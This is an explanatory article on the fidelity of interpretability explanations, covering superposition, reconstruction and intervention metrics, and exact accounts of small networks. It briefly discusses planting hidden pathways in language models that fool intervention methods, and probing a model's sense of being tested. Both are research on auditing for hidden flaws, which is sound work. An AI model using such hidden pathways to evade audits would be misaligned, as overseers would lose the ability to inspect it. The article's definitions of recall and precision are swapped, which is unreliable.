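# Do explanations of neural networks in human concepts lose precision?

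## What are explanations of a network's internals made of?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Reading the weights does not reveal how the program works, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain it. Some explanations use familiar terms, such as a label like "dog", a set of example images, or an English sentence. Others are mathematical and reproduce part or all of the computation in terms that match no everyday idea. Explanations in familiar terms are far easier to work with, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy they lose. The disagreement matters most to people who examine AI systems for hidden flaws, because they have to act on the explanation they get.

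### Neurons, activations and directions

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it outputs 0. Networks arrange their neurons in layers, each working on the output of the layer before. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while processing an input.

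Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting list of numbers. That list then runs through the whole model, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

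*new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output*

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part is a block of neurons that transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the starting list plus everything added so far.

A single number in the residual stream usually means little by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out individual positions in the list, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and keep the same computation. Inside an MLP block, the fixed function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the single neuron a natural unit. In the stream, researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighting of the numbers in an activation, such as 0.6 times the first minus 0.8 times the second.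 The weighted sum measures how strongly the activation points that way.

Many methods rely on the assumption that one direction represents one concept. This assumption works well in some cases but has known counterexamples, so it is best treated as an approximation. A feature is any direction or unit that researchers treat as one meaningful component.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early work tried to interpret neurons one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic functional unit. Some artificial neurons can be interpreted this way, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one neuron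 in ResNet50, an image classifier, responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In a small language model, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Some of this mixing is only a matter of coordinates. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record two facts about a word, whether it is a noun and whether it is singular. Each fact could have its own neuron. The layer could also spread both facts over both neurons, as in this invented case:

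| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Noun" direction (0.8 × N1 + 0.6 × N2) | "Singular" direction (0.6 × N1 − 0.8 × N2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| runs | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic here because it responds to a plural noun and to a singular verb. The two directions still recover both facts exactly.

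Superposition, a stronger idea, is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues developed it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using very small networks built for the purpose. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the smallest case, two features in a single number. For example, +1 could mean that a text is in French and −1 that it mentions a dog. Reading the positive part as "French" and the negative part as "dog" recovers both features correctly, except when a French text mentions a dog and the two values cancel to 0. If both features are rare, this almost never happens, so the network can store the second feature with very little error. But this reading depends on the cut-off at zero. A plain weighting without a cut-off leaves at least half of the variation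 in each feature unexplained, so an analyst who uses too simple a method loses precision that the network keeps.

The hypothesis has shaped recent methods, especially those that search for many more directions than there are neurons, but it is disputed. Barez and colleagues stress that it "remains a hypothesis" for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to confirm it, because a rotation like the one in the table also produces them. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since argued for going back to neurons in the MLP blocks, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

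Some neurons may seem polysemantic only because the observer sorts their inputs by meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" can seem to combine two concepts, because the word occurs in text about lenders and text about riversides, but the neuron has a single, simple trigger. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how common this is in models with 110 million to 70 billion weights. They found more overlap between two senses of one word than between two words with the same sense.

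### Cutting and naming

To explain a network's internals, an analyst first divides the network into parts, such as neurons or directions, and then names or describes each part. Sharkey and colleagues add a third step, testing the description. They also point out that in some methods the analyst starts with a concept, such as deception, and then looks for a part of the network that matches it. Both approaches produce a named part, and the explanation can lose precision in how it divides the network or in how it names the part.

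The four words in the table can illustrate both errors. An analyst who wants to know whether the layer records "singular" might settle on neuron 1 because it responds to "runs" and "cat". The name is right, since the layer does record that fact, but the part is wrong, because neuron 1 gives 0.8 for the plural "cats" and only 0.6 for the singular "runs". Suppose a colleague has found the exact "singular" direction. The words that score highest in her sample happen to be "cat", "horse" and "whale", so she labels it "animal". She has the right part but the wrong name, since "runs" is singular but not an animal, and "cats" is plural but does name animals. A better label would fix her explanation but not the first analyst's, which needs a different part.

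Real naming errors are often less extreme, and a name may fit only part of a unit's range. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned stand-ins for a layer's computation. The test measured how well one could tell a unit's activating examples from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest examples, but their scores dropped noticeably when it used examples from the whole range of responses. Someone who names a neuron from its ten strongest examples would miss this drop.

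A name can also correctly describe what activates a part without describing what the part does. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer descriptions that cover both. Shi and colleagues warn that the network may not use a feature, even one that has been described well in words. There may also be parts for which no name exists yet. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, and they deliberately do not require that people have a word for it.

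### The full trace and the one-word label

The complete record of a network's arithmetic on a given input is an explanation that is always available and always exact. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. If a network *f* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, the record of every step amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

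A full list of a network's calculations is of little use to a person. In an MLP block that takes in 1,000 numbers and has 4,000 neurons, each neuron needs 1,000 multiplications to combine its inputs and another 1,000 to contribute to the outputs. That makes 8 million multiplications for one token in one layer, and a model has many layers. A reader who worked through all of them would know why this input gave this output but would have little idea what would happen if one word changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this situation strange by the standards of other sciences, since researchers are not limited by measurement. They can observe every number in a network exactly and alter any of them at will.

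The one-word label is at the other end. A label such as "animal" takes a second to read and implies predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. It may also be false, as it was for the "singular" direction, and a reader can't tell that from the word alone.

The claim that one must choose between these ends predates most current methods. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) argued that a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful to the true cause, but that these aims almost always conflict. They held that a full trace of a deep network's prediction is far too complex to understand, but that "any simplification sacrifices faithfulness".

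Their main example concerns vocabulary. LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, can divide a picture into regions, change the colour of some, record how the classifier's answers shift, and fit a simple model to the results to show the user which regions mattered. People find regions easier to understand than pixels, but separate software draws them without regard to how the classifier reaches its decision. In the terms used above, LIME makes its cut to suit the reader. Weld and Bansal thought that an analyst who could see inside the classifier could choose a better vocabulary, but doubted that words would always be enough even then, because textures, which matter a great deal to image classifiers, are hard to describe.

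Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a shorter account does not always leave something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose whole series of positions can be reproduced from an equation and the starting conditions. A network's computation may have regularities of that kind, but this has to be checked case by case. Translating the short account into everyday words is a separate step, which can lose precision even when the simplification did not, because an exact formula may have no good English equivalent. Weld and Bansal's sentence covers both simplification and translation, while the evidence on familiar vocabulary is mainly about translation.

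### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, under some stated measure. The measure matters because an explanation can match at one level and fail at another. For example, "it multiplies two numbers" correctly predicts the output of both a program that does long multiplication and one that looks up answers in a stored table, though the two work differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. An auditor worried about untested inputs has reason to want explanatory faithfulness, because the lookup program will fail on any pair of numbers missing from its table, even if it answered every tested pair correctly.

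Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the network. An explanation can seem convincing without being true because of how people judge explanations in general. Weld and Bansal cite psychological research in which people preferred an explanation with a single clause to a compound one even when the compound one was more probable. Another experiment they cite found that offering an explanation for a statement made people think the statement was more likely to be true. Both effects make a short, confidently worded label on a neuron more convincing.

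Plausible explanations can mislead specialists too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes how two research groups studied the same small algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. It also lists plausible explanations that turned out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing inside the model. Plausibility still matters, because an explanation that nobody can follow helps no one. But a reader's sense of having understood an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful to the network, so its fidelity has to be tested against the network.

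How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. A rough explanation may be enough to nudge a model's behaviour, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more faithful one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also say what precision means. A claim that an explanation is 95 per cent faithful is meaningless unless we know which quantity was compared and on which inputs.

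## How is the fidelity of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure how faithful an explanation is to a network in four main ways. They rebuild an activation from the explanation, run the network on the rebuilt activation, use the explanation to predict when a unit will respond, or change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The same explanation can do very well on one test and fail another.

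### Rebuilding the activation

Some explanations hold enough information to rebuild the activation they describe. The usual score for the result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction, *h̄* the mean activation and E an average over many inputs, then

*FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*

The top of the fraction is the average squared error. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the bottom is the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the mean. That system scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

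FVE measures how large a reconstruction error is, but not how much it affects the network's output. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is always 10 or −10, the second is always 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, so the mean is (0, 0). The rest of the network ignores the first number and outputs the second. If the activation (10, 1) is reconstructed as (10, 0), the squared error is 1 and the squared distance from the mean is 100 + 1 = 101. The FVE is therefore 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99, even though the reconstruction has lost the only number that affects the output.

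Real models come close to this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. In the middle layers of many language models, a few numbers in the activations are enormous, and most of the variance lies along a single direction. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When a dictionary rebuilds a dominant direction with share *w* of the variance almost perfectly, the overall score understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − *w*). This factor is 101 in the two-number layer, where *w* is 100/101, and was about 890 in Qwen.

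The missing part includes information the model uses. When Delisle and Tan set the dominant direction aside during training and added it back afterwards, the reconstructions did up to 44 per cent less damage to the model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) used a cruder method on GPT-2, an early language model, keeping only the 8 directions out of 768 with the most variance. These held about 95 per cent of the variance, but the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions, which held about 99.9 per cent of the variance, perplexity was still 145.

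FVE also can't show whether an explanation in words is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a catalogue number identifies a book without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one text-based system that initially produced implausible claims ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version.

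### Running the network on the reconstruction

A more direct test puts the reconstruction in place of the real activation, lets the network finish its work, and measures how much worse the predictions become. For language models the measure is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score as

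*loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_zeroed − L_original)*

where *L_zeroed* is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A reconstruction no better than zeros scores 0 per cent, and a perfect one scores 100.

In the two-number layer, let the right answer be the second number and the loss be the squared error of the output. The original loss is 0 and the zeroed loss is 1. Keeping only one of the two numbers then gives opposite verdicts on the two measures:

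| Reconstruction of (10, 1) | FVE | Output | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.99 | 0 (should be 1) | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1 (correct) | 100% |

Loss recovered detects the error that FVE missed, but it compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero, which damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with zeros, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.5 scores 95 per cent, although the extra 0.5 may be a serious loss of ability. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer to measure the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. Their dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered, but a model with the same loss would need only 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

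The score is also an average over ordinary text. If a reconstruction drops a feature that matters for one token in a million, the average hardly changes, even if that feature is the hidden flaw an auditor is looking for. Neither loss recovered nor FVE tests the labels on a dictionary's entries, since shuffling the labels at random would not change either score. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes good reconstruction from few entries as "necessary but not sufficient" because small gains there do not reliably help with interpretability tasks.

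### Predicting when a unit fires

To test a label, one can treat it as a prediction. If a neuron's label is "pet", it should be active on inputs that contain pets and quiet on the rest. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that many published tests, some of which look quite different, fit this pattern. Three of the scores are simple ratios:

- *recall* = inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present / inputs where the unit is active
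- *precision* = inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present / inputs where the concept is present
- *IoU* (intersection over union) = inputs where both hold / inputs where at least one holds

One example is a neuron that is active only for pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
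| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the label "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well on precision, so only IoU identifies "pet" as the right label. In a very common test, people see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. This measures recall alone, so labels that are too broad score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" scored well on a measure that depends heavily on recall.

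When activations vary in strength, a correlation avoids the need for a cut-off. With *aᵢ* for the unit's activation on input *i* and *cᵢ* for the activation that the label predicts,

*correlation = average of (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c)*

where the spread is the standard deviation. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 such measures by deleting half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes it too narrow, and by adding wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should drop both times. Only five did so reliably, among them correlation and IoU, and the paper presents the checks as a minimum rather than a guarantee.

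A prediction score measures only how well a label predicts a unit's activation, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the unit affects the network's output. In the two-number layer, a label could always predict whether the first number is 10 or −10, even though that number doesn't affect the output. A label may also describe something that merely accompanies what actually activates the unit. Šekrst and Geld note that a prediction score can't distinguish the two, and that such a label may fail when the data change.

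### Changing an internal state

An intervention tests what a part of the network does. The analyst changes an internal state and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld give an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the explanation, the model first represents "Texas" and then produces "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

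The interchange intervention is a systematic version. The network processes a source input and a target input, and the analyst copies the part said to hold a concept from the first run into the second. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the new state as

*ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A(h_target) + D A(h_source)]*

*A* changes the coordinates so that concepts occupy separate positions, *D* selects the positions for the concept under test, *I* is the identity matrix, and *A⁻¹* changes the coordinates back. The explanation predicts what the network should output after each swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which this prediction is correct.

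The two-number layer needs no change of coordinates. Copying the second number from (−10, −1) into (10, 1) gives (10, −1), and the output flips from 1 to −1. Copying the first number instead gives (−10, 1), and the output stays at 1, which shows that the second number is the one that matters.

Here every swap produces a state that the layer also reaches by itself, but this is often not true in a real network. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius *r* around zero. Taking the first number from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.4*r* from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods all push states away from their natural range, and they mention published experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. Many such shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others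 can activate pathways that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, so the network gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, is trained to choose a direction that produces the predicted answers. On a task about "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came through the most visible kinds of planted pathway. Distance from the natural states was of little use in detecting this, since successes through a planted pathway on that task were, if anything, closer to the natural states.

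The results were less worrying in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 per cent in one setting, where Liu and Chen had prevented the search from using the direction that carried the information. Their check can't reliably detect cases where every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule such cases out.

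A successful intervention may also fail to settle what a state encodes. Šekrst and Geld discuss a state that a text-based system labels as a model's belief that it is being tested. When researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, the system's measure of that awareness moved as expected, but the same would happen if the state encoded only that the prompt looks artificial. The fidelity score also depends on which inputs and interventions the analyst tries. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore defines it as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions.

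### What a restricted vocabulary can cost

With a measure of fidelity in hand, one can write down the trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did so for LIME, the method that explains single predictions by changing parts of an input. LIME chooses the explanation

*ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]*

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the input, and *G* is the set of allowed explanations, such as short weighted lists of words. *L* measures how far the explanation *g* departs from the classifier on inputs near *x*, and *πₓ* gives nearer inputs more weight. *Ω* is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of words in the list. LIME searches for the explanation with the smallest sum of *L* and *Ω*.

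*Ω* penalises long explanations. Whether an explanation uses familiar terms depends on an earlier choice of *G* and of the parts that it may mention, and a poor choice can make an accurate explanation impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of picture regions, however long, can explain this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

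The general rule is simple. Let *A* be all possible descriptions and *F* the familiar ones among them. For any length limit *k*,

*best fidelity in F at length ≤ k  ≤  best fidelity in A at length ≤ k*

Every description in *F* is also in *A*, so restricting descriptions to familiar terms can never raise the best achievable fidelity, provided that fidelity and length are measured the same way for both sets. A search of *F* may still find a better description than a search of *A*, because good descriptions can be hard to find in the larger set.

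The inequality does not determine the size of the gap, which may be zero. In the two-number layer, suppose a description may mention only one number and everyday language has a word only for the first. Restricting descriptions to everyday language does not lower the best FVE, because the first number gives the highest FVE anyway. But it lowers the best loss recovered from 100 per cent to 0.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured a gap of this kind in a feature dictionary for a task of predicting which of two names comes next. The ten features with the largest values explained 84 per cent of the activation's variance, while the ten most selective for names explained 21 per cent. All fifteen features that the researchers had linked to names explained 30.7 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the full dictionary. But these are only the features relevant to one task, and others may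 be describable in everyday words. The result shows how much variance a narrow vocabulary leaves unexplained, and the output may not depend on that variance.

Complexity and unfamiliarity are separate drawbacks of an explanation. The "singular" direction from the earlier example, 0.6 × N1 − 0.8 × N2, is a very short description, but without its label it would mean nothing to most readers. A list of every singular word in English would be familiar but many thousands of entries long. Readers can trade one drawback for the other to some extent, because learning a new concept shortens every later description that uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. Only the second decreases when the reader learns a new term.

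### Faithful to outputs, mechanism or task

An explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its internal steps or capturing the task the network is good at. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula explained 92 per cent of the variance in those predictions but only 67 per cent of the variance in the real costs. The network explained 87 per cent of the variance in the real costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to the data explained 78 per cent. The formula fitted to the predictions had missed the part of the behaviour that made the network better than a linear formula.

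The right target depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to learn what drives insurance costs should use the formula fitted to the data. An auditor should want an explanation that matches the network even where the network is wrong, since the audit is meant to find those mistakes. Loss recovered is not ideal for an audit because it scores predictions against real text. A reconstruction could change many predictions, some for the better and some for the worse, without changing the average loss. Gao and colleagues also report the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the replacement, which would detect such changes.

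### When simplification is acceptable

Low fidelity isn't always a defect. Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that strict fidelity has never been required in science, which is full of idealisations (deliberate distortions in a theory or model). Sullivan is replying to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" and that such models should not be used for high-stakes decisions.

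The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that such distortions can help people understand. The ideal gas law treats molecules as tiny spheres that do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, and a more accurate equation would make this harder to see. Potochnik also discusses a model of food sharing among vampire bats that assumes an infinite population without sexual reproduction. These false assumptions exclude other influences on evolution so that biologists can study the one pattern that interests them.

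LIME can be defended in the same way. Its weighted list computes something much simpler than the classifier does, but it may still identify what made the difference to a prediction. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) accepts the comparison with scientific models but insists that a model must be objective and refer to the facts it represents.

However, the comparison holds only if we know where an explanation is accurate. Chemists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, for instance at high pressure. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) objects that explainable AI generally produces simple approximations without testing them properly or establishing where they hold. LIME partly addresses this because it can estimate how well its list fits the classifier near the input and show the user that figure. But a good fit near one input may falsely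 reassure users about other inputs.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* uses a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those known to match what it models, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. Users who know that the reconstruction (10, 0) keeps the first number and drops the second can safely use it for questions about the first, but they couldn't work out which number to trust from the score of 0.99 alone.

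## What does an exact mathematical account look like, and what does it cost?

The full record of a network's arithmetic is always exact, but nobody can learn much from it. Researchers want a shorter exact account: a formula or procedure that a person could follow and that reproduces the computation to within a stated error. They have found one for a few small networks, the best known of which learned to add.

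### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. The inputs were numbers from 0 to 112, and training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too, so it had found a general method.

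Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights:

1. The network turns the first number *a* into two wave values, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same with the second number *b*. The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The two values give each number a position on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP parts combine the waves using two identities from school trigonometry:
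 *cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*
 *sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)*
3. The output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score:
 *cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)*

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero and after every full turn. The score is therefore highest when *a + b − c* is 0 or a multiple of 113, which is true only of the right answer.

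The same procedure works by hand for modulus 7. Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, whose sum is 8 and whose remainder is 1. With *k* = 1, one step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes the pair (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). The identities then give

*cos(w · 8) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62*
*sin(w · 8) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78*

These are the coordinates of the number 1 on the circle, because eight steps are one full turn and one step more. The scores for all seven candidates follow, together with those from a second wave with *k* = 2:

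| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Both waves give the correct answer a score of 1, but their highest-scoring wrong answers differ, so adding the waves widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding waves matters even more with modulus 113, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single wave. The network used five waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

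A weighted sum of the five scores explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's real output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5 per cent had slightly hurt the network's performance. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others improved it a little. The account is exact in the sense that its error is small and known, and there are few enough possible inputs to check them all.

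Everyday labels would work badly here. The cosine wave with *k* = 42 is highest for the numbers 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78, and someone trying to name it from those examples would find no theme. The pattern is obvious to a person who knows the Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into waves. The account became understandable once researchers recognised the mathematics, which was all in textbooks already. Others could then look for the same method in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in an image-generating model that answers sums with pictures.

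### Similar networks, different algorithms

It would be natural to assume that any similar network adds in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two small transformers that had learned addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. In the other, attention was constant, so it always gave both numbers equal weight. That network placed the numbers on a circle as before, but then took the point halfway between them and worked out which slice of the circle it lay in. They call this the Pizza, and its score for a candidate is

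*|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))*

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the first factor is 0.62, so the right answer's score is 0.62 instead of 1 but is still the highest. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the factor is 0 and every candidate scores the same. The network compensates by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one may not be opposite on another. It answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

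On a single circle with modulus 59, both formulas give the same candidate the highest score for every pair, because the extra factor is never zero and is the same for all candidates. Distinguishing the formulas therefore requires comparing the sizes of the scores. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

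Which algorithm a network learns seems to depend on which operations it can easily perform. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons with a cut-off at zero can easily compute. As Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, it switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some used shapes other than circles.

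*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same abstract algorithm but differ in the details. Someone who wants to know which inputs a network will get wrong still needs those details, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

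### Several exact accounts of one network

The Clock and the Pizza are accounts of different networks, and researchers could use measurements to choose between them. The choice is harder when two accounts fit the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) treats an explanation as an algorithm plus a claim about where in the network it runs. It studies networks small enough for researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. At every stage, incompatible candidates passed the same tests.

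For example, suppose a unit acts as a logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "A and B" if "high" stands for "true", but "A or B" if "low" stands for "true", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input. The unit itself gives no reason to prefer either one, although the rest of the network might.

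One response in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is to require only that an explanation predict behaviour or let people control it. This is enough for an auditor who wants to know what a network will output, but it does not help one who wants to know whether the network represents "A and B" or "A or B". Questions about what a model believes or intends are closer to the second question.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

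*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to grade explanations that doesn't depend on whether anyone feels they understand them. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method, a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a vague or mistaken explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy.

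The test case was a set of 151 small transformers, all trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The explanation is short. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off:

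| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its paths and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without exploiting the fact that some parts barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

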